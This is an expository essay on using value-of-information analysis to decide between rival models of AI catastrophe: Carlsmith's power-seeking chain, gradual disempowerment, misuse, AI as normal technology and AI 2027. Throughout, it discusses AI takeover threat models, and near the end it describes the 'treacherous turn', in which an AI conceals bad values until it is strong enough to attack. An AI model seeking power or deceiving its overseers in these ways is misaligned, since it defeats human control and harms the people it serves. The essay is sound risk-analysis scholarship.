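# Valuing evidence that would decide between rival models of AI catastrophe

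## Structural uncertainty and the value of information

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is that AI systems will kill or disempower people on a very large scale, and many also disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen. One expert may expect an AI system to escape its developers' control and act against them. Another may think that far-fetched and worry about people using AI to make weapons, and a sceptic may think every such story contains a step that will never happen. Value-of-information analysis, a part of decision theory, is a way to calculate how much it would be worth to learn which account is right before having to act. Statisticians and engineers developed it in the 1960s for problems such as sampling and competitive bidding.

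Suppose one expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%. They may agree on the causal steps that would lead to catastrophe, and their order, and disagree only about how probable each step is. This is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure everyone accepts. Or they may disagree about which causes, steps and links the model should contain, which is structural uncertainty.

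A damp patch on a bedroom ceiling shows the difference. Two builders agree that rain is coming in through a cracked tile, but one thinks it leaks in one storm out of ten and the other in one out of two. Watching the tile for a winter would settle their disagreement. A third builder thinks that the roof is sound and the water comes from a bathroom pipe. The tile plays no part in her account, so better measurements of it won't help her and the others agree on a repair. Checking the patch after two dry weeks would help, since a leaking tile can't easily explain a patch that is still growing. She and one of the others might even give the same odds that the ceiling will come down by spring, so people can agree on the headline probability and still have a structural disagreement.

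### Actions, states and losses

A decision analysis starts from a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state (its probability before any new evidence) and a number for how good each action turns out to be in each state (Ponssard, 1974, *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*). With catastrophes it is easier to measure how bad the outcomes are, so the numbers here are losses, and lower is better. The expected loss of an action is its average loss over the states, weighted by their probabilities. The standard rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss.

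Doss-Gollin (2026) illustrates the method in *Value of Imperfect Information* with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 30%. Carrying the umbrella costs $5 whether or not it rains. Going without it costs $50 if it rains and nothing otherwise.

| Action | Loss if it rains (30%) | Loss if it stays dry (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | $5 | $5 | $5 |
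| Leave it at home | $50 | $0 | $15 |

So the walker should carry it, even though on seven days in ten she won't need it.

Now suppose she could learn the day's weather for certain before leaving the house. On wet days she would carry the umbrella and lose $5, and on dry days she would leave it at home and lose nothing. Her expected loss would be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0, or $1.50. Knowing the weather is therefore worth $5.00 − $1.50 = $3.50 to her, and she shouldn't pay more than that for it. All of the $3.50 comes from the dry days, when she saves $5 by not carrying the umbrella.

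This amount is the value of perfect information: how much the expected loss would fall if the uncertainty disappeared before the choice. Write L(a, s) for the loss from action a in state s, and p(s) for the probability of the state. Then

value of perfect information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) minₐ L(a, s)

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. In the first, the decision maker must use a single action for all states, so she averages over the states and then picks the action with the lowest average. In the second, she learns the state before choosing, so she picks the best action for each state. The formula works the same way if the states are rival models of AI catastrophe instead of weather, and the actions are policies.

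### Imperfect evidence

Real evidence rarely removes all doubt. Doss-Gollin gives the walker a forecast that predicts rain on 90% of the days that turn out wet and dry weather on 80% of the days that turn out dry. To use it, she needs Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. It multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A 30% chance of rain is odds of 3 to 7. A forecast of rain has probability 0.90 on a wet day and 0.20 on a dry one, so its likelihood ratio is 4.5 in favour of rain. The odds become 13.5 to 7, a probability of about 66%. A forecast of dry weather has probability 0.10 on a wet day and 0.80 on a dry one, so its ratio is one eighth and it lowers the chance of rain from 30% to about 5%. Evidence that is equally probable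 under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, even if it is surprising.

With the forecast in hand, the walker does the following. On the 41% of days when the forecast is for rain, she carries the umbrella and loses $5. On the other 59% she leaves it at home and runs a 5% risk of losing $50, for an expected loss of about $2.54. The average over both kinds of day is $3.55, against $5 with no forecast, so the forecast is worth $1.45 to her. That is the value of a test, which the literature calls the expected value of sample information: how much the expected loss would fall if the decision maker saw one imperfect piece of evidence before choosing. In symbols,

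value of a test = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σ p(z) minₐ Σₛ p(s | z) L(a, s)

where the outer sum in the second term runs over the possible results z, and p(s | z) is the probability of state s after result z.

A test can never be worth more than perfect information. If the walker knew the weather, she would make the best choice for each day. She would do at least as well in every state as she would with any plan based on the forecast, and so at least as well on average. A test also can't be worth less than nothing, because the walker is free to ignore it. Doss-Gollin presents both limits as Blackwell's theorem. In practice, the upper limit can be used to rule out any study that costs more than perfect information would be worth, without working out how accurate the study is. In *Information Collection*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, de Neufville teaches the value of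 perfect information as the upper bound and the value of sample information as the exact value of a test.

Both limits apply to averages calculated from the decision maker's own probabilities. On three days in a hundred, it rains despite a dry forecast, and the walker gets soaked, a $50 loss she would have avoided if she hadn't looked at the forecast. If she is wrong about how reliable the forecast is, it could also hurt her on average. This is a small worry for weather forecasts, which have a long track record, but a much larger one for evidence about events that have never happened.

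### When information is worth nothing

The walker should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain times $50 is more than $5, that is, whenever the chance is above 10%. Suppose her forecast is poorer than Doss-Gollin's and predicts rain on 80% of wet days but also on 40% of dry ones. A forecast of rain raises her probability of rain from 30% to 46%, and a forecast of dry weather lowers it to 12.5%. Both are above 10%, so she carries the umbrella either way, and the forecast is worth nothing to her even though it changes her beliefs. A forecast of dry weather would change her decision only if it were nearly four times as probable on a dry day as on a wet one. It is three times as probable with the poorer forecast and eight times as probable with Doss-Gollin's.

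The general reason is that, for any fixed action, the expected loss after each possible test result, averaged over the results, equals the expected loss before the test. So if the same action is best after every result, the test does not lower expected loss. It follows that, for someone who has precise probabilities and maximises expected value (here, minimises expected loss), information has value only if some possible result would change the choice. The rest of the subject depends on this principle. People who can't put a single number on their uncertainty need a different treatment, and so do people who want evidence to settle an argument with someone else, as concerned and sceptical forecasters of AI risk might.

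The principle also means that information is worth most to the walker when she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and leaving it, rather than when she is most unsure whether it will rain. She is indifferent at a 10% chance of rain, where perfect information would be worth $4.50. It would be worth $2.50 at 50%, and 50 cents or less at 1% or 90%.

An experiment can be well worth paying for even if it probably won't change the decision. Ponssard gives an example in which a venture loses 100 with probability 80% and gains 350 with probability 20%. Its expected value is −10, so the investor should decline, and perfect information would be worth 0.2 × 350 = 70. An experiment has three possible results. It lowers the chance of success to 10% with probability 60%, raises it to 25% with probability 30%, and raises it to 70% with probability 10%. The investor still declines after the first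 result. The venture is worth 12.5 after the second and 215 after the third, so the experiment is worth about 25, most of which comes from the third result.

Ponssard describes this experiment without likelihood ratios. He gives the beliefs that each result would lead to and how often each result would occur, which is often a natural way to talk about evidence one hasn't seen yet. The average of these later beliefs, weighted by how often each would occur, must equal the present belief, because someone who expects the evidence to make her more worried on average should already be more worried. Here the average is 20.5% against a starting 20%, which is close enough for an illustration.

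### From sampling problems to the structure of models

Ponssard took his figures from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued 2000). Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote it to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of ordinary sampling problems, such as whether a larger sample is worth its cost. It has sections on the expected value of perfect information and of sample information.

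Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, extended the idea beyond sampling in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He first criticized Claude Shannon's theory of information for measuring information by probabilities alone. Under Shannon's measure, news of losing everything on the stock market carries as much information as news of having whale steak for supper, if the two events are equally probable. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for what the news would mean for the person who received it.

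Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknowns. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to the company's expected profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing it is far more useful because the company can bid just below it. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate values. An analyst therefore can't find the value of answering several open questions by valuing each one separately and adding up the results.

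In these examples, the model is known. Health economists were among those who had to ask what happens when it isn't, since public bodies use models of costs and benefits to decide which treatments to fund. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011) reports that analysts usually put probability distributions on the parameters and ran simulations, but explored structural assumptions only informally, by showing the results under a few alternative scenarios.

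Bojke, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models*, had already objected that this leaves the decision maker to judge which structure is credible. They reviewed the literature and found two more formal methods, averaging the results of several models and selecting the model that fits or predicts best. They thought neither suitable. They proposed writing the structural question into the model as another uncertain quantity. For the damp ceiling, that would mean a single model with a switch for tile or pipe and a probability for each setting. The switch is then a state, like rain or no rain, so the formula for the value of perfect information applies to it. The formula cannot be applied to a set of scenarios without probabilities.

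Three years later Bojke, Claxton and colleagues (2009), in *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, sorted the structural questions in health models into four groups: which treatments to compare, which events to include, which statistical methods to use for estimation, and clinical uncertainty. They tried the methods for characterizing this uncertainty on four models, one for each group, and concluded that only uncertainty written directly into the model can inform a decision to pay for more research. That conclusion is perhaps too strong, because probabilities placed on whole models can also inform the decision, as long as the analyst keeps the loss from each action under each model and doesn't just report an average.

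Haji Ali Afzali and Karnon (2015), in *Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations*, found that national funding bodies, including Australia's, still gave this kind of uncertainty relatively little attention in their guidelines. The probability for the switch also has to come from somewhere. Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel (2006), in *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty*, formally questioned experts and then had to compare different ways of combining their answers.

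## Writing down the rival models of AI catastrophe

Before experts can assign probabilities to rival models, someone has to write the models down. Health economists usually have a working model to start from, but arguments about AI catastrophe mostly come as essays, so an analyst has to turn each essay into a model that fits the same table of actions and losses as the others. Each model has to name the causal steps that lead to a catastrophe and end in the same outcome as its rivals. It also has to specify how each available action would affect that outcome, because the formulas for the value of information require a loss for every pair of action and model.

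A model that yields only a probability of catastrophe fails on the last point. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 10%, and a government is considering whether to require a licence for training very large AI models. The licence might cut the risk to 2%, leave it unchanged because the danger comes from somewhere else, or raise it to 12% by driving developers into secrecy. The 10% is compatible with all three outcomes, so the government can't use it to decide, however carefully the forecaster arrived at it.

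### Two ways of losing control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave an early and unusually explicit model of AI takeover. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. He argues that they will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. If their goals are wrong, people will therefore face an adversary, unlike with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

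His argument has six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had come true.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
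| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the numbers unstable. When he used low and then high guesses for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect powerful systems sooner or to think they would be harder to control. Those two changes would call for different measures.

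Carlsmith deliberately left out ways to lower the risk, but they are easy to add to the chain. Halving the probability of any one step halves the total, provided the other probabilities stay the same. Research on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want) would act on the third step. Governments might affect the fifth by responding to early disasters with recalls, new laws or bans. Carlsmith also describes how safety measures could fail if they are expensive and nobody coordinates, because careful developers would then fall behind reckless ones. The last step is a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be, so in a decision analysis it belongs with the losses.

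Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps more importantly because these systems can't run without human work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to replace people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies then has little more reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by oil. Companies can use their new wealth to shape laws and culture in their favour, which makes the process harder to stop. Eventually people may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

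Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique, points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. In a written-out model, that assumption is another step that needs a probability.

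In this model, aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenues to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI to work only temporarily, because the more the limits hold back firms and countries, the more those firms and countries gain by evading them. Some remedies could backfire. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone, citizens will depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

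The model also makes it harder to choose a common outcome. In its milder version, people stay rich but lose any say over the future. Counting only deaths would miss that harm, while counting only disempowerment would miss a pandemic that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors in charge. A workable outcome would have to include both harms and set a date, such as the 2070 date Carlsmith used.

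### Misuse, and AI as normal technology

People who worry about misuse have disasters like such a pandemic in mind. In their model, people use AI to cause the catastrophe. AI companies describe versions of this model in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's framework, which starts from catastrophic outcomes, maps the causal pathways that could produce them, and sets its risk thresholds by how far an AI model would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios. This implies comparing the model's help with what an attacker could find elsewhere, since easily available help adds little risk. But the assessment finds that Meta could identify the steps of each pathway more precisely, and it suggests using event trees or fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how failures combine.

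A misuse catastrophe might follow this chain of events. Someone wants to cause mass harm and gets access to a capable AI model. The model gives them help they could not have got otherwise. They build a weapon and use it before anyone stops them, and public defences fail to contain the damage.

People who accept this whole chain can still disagree about where to break it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society.

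Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their own model a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. In slides of the same name, based on the same work, Narayanan puts the timescale at decades. In a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI capabilities and its effect on society. Developers have to turn capabilities into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change, which may be the slowest part. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. In their model, harm, like benefit, comes when people deploy AI, so there are many opportunities to prevent it.

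Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI systems cannot escape these limits by improving their own design, because most of the limits lie outside the systems. They think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment first. They still take accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment seriously, and discuss each at length. But they chose not to put probabilities on any of this, so someone else would have to supply them for a decision analysis. They advise policymakers to build resilience, encourage adoption and reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make things much worse.

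The scenario *AI 2027*, published in the same month as their essay, presents the opposite view of self-improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Their model leads to much the same danger as Carlsmith's, but they give more attention to the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. With this loop, governments have less time to learn from early disasters.

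The table describes the four main models. Some of its entries on harm are inferred from a model's causal path rather than claimed by that model's proponents.

| Model | Causal path | Where people can interrupt it | Measures that help | Measures that may do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Capable planning systems with wrong goals seek power, and people fail to stop them | Before deployment, or after early failures | Alignment research, testing, coordination among developers | Costly precautions that only careful developers take |
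| Gradual loss of influence | AI replaces human work, and institutions stop depending on people | While institutions still need people | Human oversight, taxes on AI revenues, international agreement | State support that leaves citizens dependent; limits in only a few countries |
| Human misuse | Attackers use AI to build and use a weapon they could not otherwise have made | Access to AI, building the weapon, the attack, containing the damage | Safeguards on AI models, stronger public defences | Open access where it helps attackers more than defenders; reliance on one chokepoint |
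| AI as normal technology | Capabilities become products, which people and institutions slowly adopt | Many points during deployment | Resilience, wider adoption, better information | Drastic restrictions meant to prevent superintelligence |

A strict limit on who may train or use the most powerful AI could prevent a takeover and make misuse harder. It would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, since licensed and obedient systems could still replace people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would do harm. A government deciding on such a limit therefore has a reason to find out which model is right.

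### Telling rivals from companions

Two models are rivals only if they can't both be right. Misuse and takeover aren't rivals in this sense, because both can happen, even in the same year. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists both AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control among the worst possible outcomes, and says that experts disagree about how likely they are.

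Suppose an analyst treats misuse and takeover as rivals anyway and gives each a weight of 50%. If the police then foil an AI-assisted attack, the analyst would raise the weight on misuse and so lower the weight on takeover, even though the attack is not evidence against takeover. To avoid this, the analyst can use combinations as the states: neither danger is real, only misuse is, only takeover is, or both are. Each further danger doubles the number of combinations, so ten dangers would give 1,024. In practice, the analyst would merge the combinations that call for the same action.

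Planners can work with overlapping scenarios as long as they don't treat them as mutually exclusive. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sets possible emergency responses against four classes of scenario: concentration of power, loss of control, attacks that combine AI with biology, and attacks that combine AI with hacking. Within each class, it selects scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. This is a sensible way to check a set of responses for gaps, but counting the scenarios doesn't show how probable each danger is.

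Narayanan and Kapoor's model is a rival to Carlsmith's because they deny that controlling AI requires aligning it first. It is also a rival to Kulveit and colleagues' gradual model, in which AI replaces human work almost everywhere, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of work to remain for people, including controlling AI. They accept the danger of misuse and dispute only the remedy, so their model is not a rival to the misuse model. Carlsmith's model and the gradual one are also compatible. They conflict only if someone claims that aligning AI systems with their owners' wishes would be enough to make the future safe.

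Other disagreements are only about the parameters. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's six steps but gives each of them 90% gets a total of 53%, about ten times his original figure, from the same model. A sceptic who puts a step at zero may also be using Carlsmith's model with a different number, if she simply finds the step hard to believe. But if she has in mind a mechanism that would block the step, such as the slow pace at which institutions change, her model has a different structure and she should write it down.

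Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle position between their model and *AI 2027* is hard to construct. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they warn that combining the models risks inconsistency, and that if their own model is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. Yet two months later, they and three *AI 2027* authors joined the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in publishing a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

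The statement contains eleven points of agreement. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also accept that the world would not be normal at all if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen. The *AI 2027* side thought it more likely than not, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, and that the need for real-world feedback limits the pace.

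Both sides also want alignment research, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and they want governments to watch for rapid AI progress made in secret. If a measure makes sense under both models, learning which model is right won't change the decision to adopt it, though it might change how much to spend. The information is worth more for measures that make sense under only one model, such as drastic restrictions.

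Some of the remaining disputes are about priorities rather than causes. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Four are about how AI works and spreads, including the claims that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse and that control without alignment is enough. The other two are that society can give speculative risks a low priority and that it shouldn't prepare for risks that are too far off. People could agree on every causal link and still disagree about these two, so evidence about the models wouldn't settle them.

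### Chains and alternatives

A chain requires every step to happen, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. Six steps at 80% each give 26%. If a forecaster splits every step in two, each half-step should get about 89%, which keeps the total at 26%. But people are reluctant to go that high. If she gives each of the twelve half-steps 80% as well, the total drops to 7%.

When there are alternative paths to catastrophe, any one of them is enough, and the error goes the other way. If the paths are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one minus the probability that none occurs. Five paths at 5% each give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the forecaster splits each path into two variants, the variants should share the original 5%. If she gives each variant 5%, the total rises to about 40%. So a sceptic who asks for more detail about each step tends to reach a low probability,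 and a worrier who keeps thinking of new paths tends to reach a high one, even if neither has learned anything about AI.

The total also depends on how the paths are related. It is 5% if the same circumstances would trigger all five, so that they happen together or not at all, and 25% if no two can happen together. When people estimate a step in a chain, they often fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, much else has probably gone wrong too, and the next step may be more likely than it seems today.

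Carlsmith discusses these problems and tries rewording his argument. A version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe, as does a version phrased in terms of things turning out fine. But he made the versions consistent on purpose, and he doubts that the exercise removed much bias. He also points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

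His total is a lower bound even for takeover, because a takeover could happen without one of his steps. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases. The total also excludes misuse and gradual disempowerment, so his 5% is not directly comparable to someone else's estimate for AI catastrophes of every kind.

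### Maps of the whole debate

The most systematic way to avoid such mismatches would be to put everyone's steps and paths on a single map. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) reports an attempt to do this, building on an earlier diagram by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The MTAIR team read the literature and consulted experts. Their map begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers the routes to human-level AI, the speed of later progress, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, and the effects of safety research. It ends with different kinds of failure, including sudden takeover and gradual loss of control.

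The team meant to add probabilities from experts and calculate, for example, how much a given line of safety research would lower the risk. This was still mostly a plan when they began publishing the map in 2021. The 2022 report describes initial software that can accept probability estimates.

Adding numbers to the map would not have been enough to make it ready for a decision analysis. An arrow in the map means that information about one item should change the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, a barometer reading helps predict a storm, but changing the reading would not prevent the storm. To work out what a policy would do, an analyst needs to know which arrows represent causes.

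Maps of this kind also take 200 to 400 expert hours for each argument, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating them. The thesis proposes AMTAIR, a system in which a language model does most of this work. The model first extracts the claims in a text and the links between them, then attaches probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram with a probability for each claim given the claims that feed into it.

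The same chapter's version of Carlsmith's argument differs from the original. It lists six premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and reports a total of about 5%. These are not Carlsmith's figures, and they multiply to 6.4%. Some of the premises also differ. The first is about transformative AI "this century", while Carlsmith wrote about a particular kind of system by 2070. Anyone who uses a map like this, whether a person or a machine drew it, should check it against the text and ideally with the author.

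### When people use different variables

A more basic objection to a shared map is that people who disagree often divide the world up differently. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on forecasting methods, gives the example of Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general, so two questions about how governments would handle two crises look nearly redundant to him. Bernice has a separate view of each crisis and needs both questions. A map with one box for competence would fit Arjun's view but not Bernice's, and a map with two unconnected boxes would do the reverse.

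This happens even among people who broadly share a model. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as a similar but not identical list of claims. One claim is that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

This is a bigger problem for people with opposed models. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, identified quite different cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's mind) from the ones they see. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned the question in their essay, because they think the obstacles to superintelligence would remain either way. A diagram centred on self-improvement would look neutral to Alexander, but it would already assume his model. Narayanan and Kapoor also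 reject his side's requests for a detailed scenario of 2035 or 2045, because they think the exercise is meaningful only for people who share the *AI 2027* worldview.

The forecasting essay proposes that each person draw their own diagram and that both people then make forecasts on both diagrams. If Bernice fills in Arjun's diagram with her own numbers, they can see whether they disagree about a probability, about how strongly one thing affects another, or about which things belong in the diagram. Narayanan and Kapoor have had more success with moderated conversations than with written rebuttals, because each side can ask what the other means before answering.

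A decision analysis also needs less agreement than a shared map does. One model can be based on incentives and misaligned goals and another on the speed of institutional change, and the analyst doesn't have to translate between them as long as both give a loss for the same actions. The parties do have to agree on what the actions are and what counts as a catastrophe, which can be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so on their understanding a policy that takes effect "when a company builds strong AGI" might never begin. *AI 2027* implies that the same policy could begin within a few years.

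## Putting the rival models into one analysis

The government considering a licence for training very large AI models can treat each possible effect of the licence as a rival model. The numbers are invented and leave out the cost of the licence itself.

| Model | Risk without the licence | Risk with the licence |
|---|---|---|
| The licence prevents most of the danger | 10% | 2% |
| The danger comes from somewhere else | 10% | 10% |
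| The licence drives developers into secrecy | 10% | 12% |

The government can make only one choice, so its analyst needs a way to use all three rows at once.

### Separate results for each model

The simplest method is to hand over the table as it stands, which requires no judgement about which model is right. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) gives an example of what the table can hide. It compared open surgery for a swollen artery in the abdomen with a newer operation that works from inside the blood vessel. A trial had followed patients for three years on average, and a model extended the results over their lifetimes. Under the main assumptions, the newer operation had a 1.1% chance of being worth its cost. Changing each of three disputed assumptions separately raised this to 2.0%, 8.1% and 6.7%.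 Changing all three together raised it to 52%, which would be hard to guess from the separate results.

Two officials could also read the licence table and reach opposite decisions without either saying how probable they think each row is. Because the best action depends on the row, nobody can calculate the value of learning which row is right without those probabilities.

### A larger model with a switch

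Bojke, Claxton and colleagues (2006) would add an indicator variable to the model to represent the structural question. For the licence, the variable would take the value 1, 2 or 3, and the model would use the risk from the matching row. Once each value has a probability, the analyst can calculate how much it would be worth to learn the true value.

In 2011, Jackson and colleagues made this the first step of a general framework. The analyst expands the model until it has a parameter for every structural choice, then looks for data. If there are relevant data, she runs the model with and without the parameter and averages the results, giving more weight to the version that predicts better. If there are none, she asks experts for a probability distribution for the parameter. Most structural questions about AI catastrophe would need experts, because nobody has data on the outcome.

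The new variable can also be a dial, which takes any value in a range. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) would ideally build one larger model that contains the separate models as special cases, though they admit this can take a lot of work. A dial for how quickly institutions adapt to AI, from months to decades, would cover much of the dispute between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor, and the positions in between. But Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle position is hard to construct, so they might prefer a switch. Medical statisticians face the same choice. Jackson and colleagues note that some people see a major difference between a treatment that has a very small effect and one that has none. A switch can represent that difference by giving "no effect" its own probability.

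An analyst can use several switches, one for each structural question, such as whether people can control AI without aligning it or whether the economy will go on needing human work. She can then work out the value of answering each question separately. But she also needs a probability for every combination of answers, and multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers is correct only if the answers are unrelated. Jackson and colleagues multiplied in this way for the eight combinations of their three disputed assumptions, and found a 7% chance that the newer operation was worth its cost. Two of the assumptions concerned whether the choice of operation affected later deaths, one from heart disease and the other from the swollen artery. When Jackson and colleagues treated these two as either both true or both false, the chance rose to 11%.

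### Averaging over whole models

Models of AI catastrophe may have so little in common that nobody can merge them. The analyst can then run each one separately and average the results:

p(outcome | action) = Σₖ wₖ p(outcome | action, model k)

Here wₖ is the model weight, the probability that model k is right, and the weights add up to 1. This gives the same answer as a larger model with a single switch at the top. It requires only that every model covers the same actions and outcome. Jackson and colleagues pass on the statistician David Draper's advice to choose models that "stake out the corners" of what is plausible. Averaging several models that reach much the same conclusion adds nothing.

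The result can depend heavily on the weights. Jackson and colleagues derived weights from the same medical data in two standard ways. The newer operation had a 7% chance of being worth its cost under one method and a 35% chance under the other, which penalises complicated models more heavily. Weights for models of AI catastrophe have to come mostly from judgement, which leaves even more room for disagreement.

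With equal weights on the models, the average risk in the licence table is 8% with the licence and 10% without it, so the government should adopt it. If the government could first learn which model was right, it would still adopt the licence under the first model, be indifferent under the second, and reject it under the third. The average risk would then be (2 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 7.3%, so the information is worth a reduction in risk of about 0.7 percentage points.

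The analyst has to keep a separate row for each model, because the value of learning which model is right can't be calculated from the averages alone. If the licence cut the risk to 8% under every model, the averages would still be 8% and 10%, but learning which model was right would be worth nothing.

### Bostrom and Goertzel in one fault tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, combined the views of two people who disagree about AI. Nick Bostrom is the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who criticised the book. Baum and colleagues put both views into a fault tree with six conditions for catastrophe:

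- Superintelligent AI is possible.
- Someone builds an early version that improves itself.
- People fail to contain it.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing else, such as another AI, deters it from doing harm.

All six conditions have to hold, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and last probabilities to 1 for convenience, because the dispute didn't concern them. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the other three.

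On containment, Bostrom expects what he calls a treacherous turn. An AI with bad values would behave well while it was weak, because it had worked out that people would otherwise reprogram it, and would attack once it was strong enough. Goertzel thinks that sustained deception is too hard, and that an AI with bad values would give itself away before it had learned to deceive anyone. Baum and colleagues call this the sordid stumble.

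Bostrom thinks human values are so complex that people may well fail to give AI safe goals even if they try hard. Goertzel thinks values are harder to teach than most other concepts, but not extraordinarily so.

The last disagreement is about whether a badly designed AI would keep its goals. Bostrom expects it to protect them, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds would arrive at the same values, which people might find acceptable.

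| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
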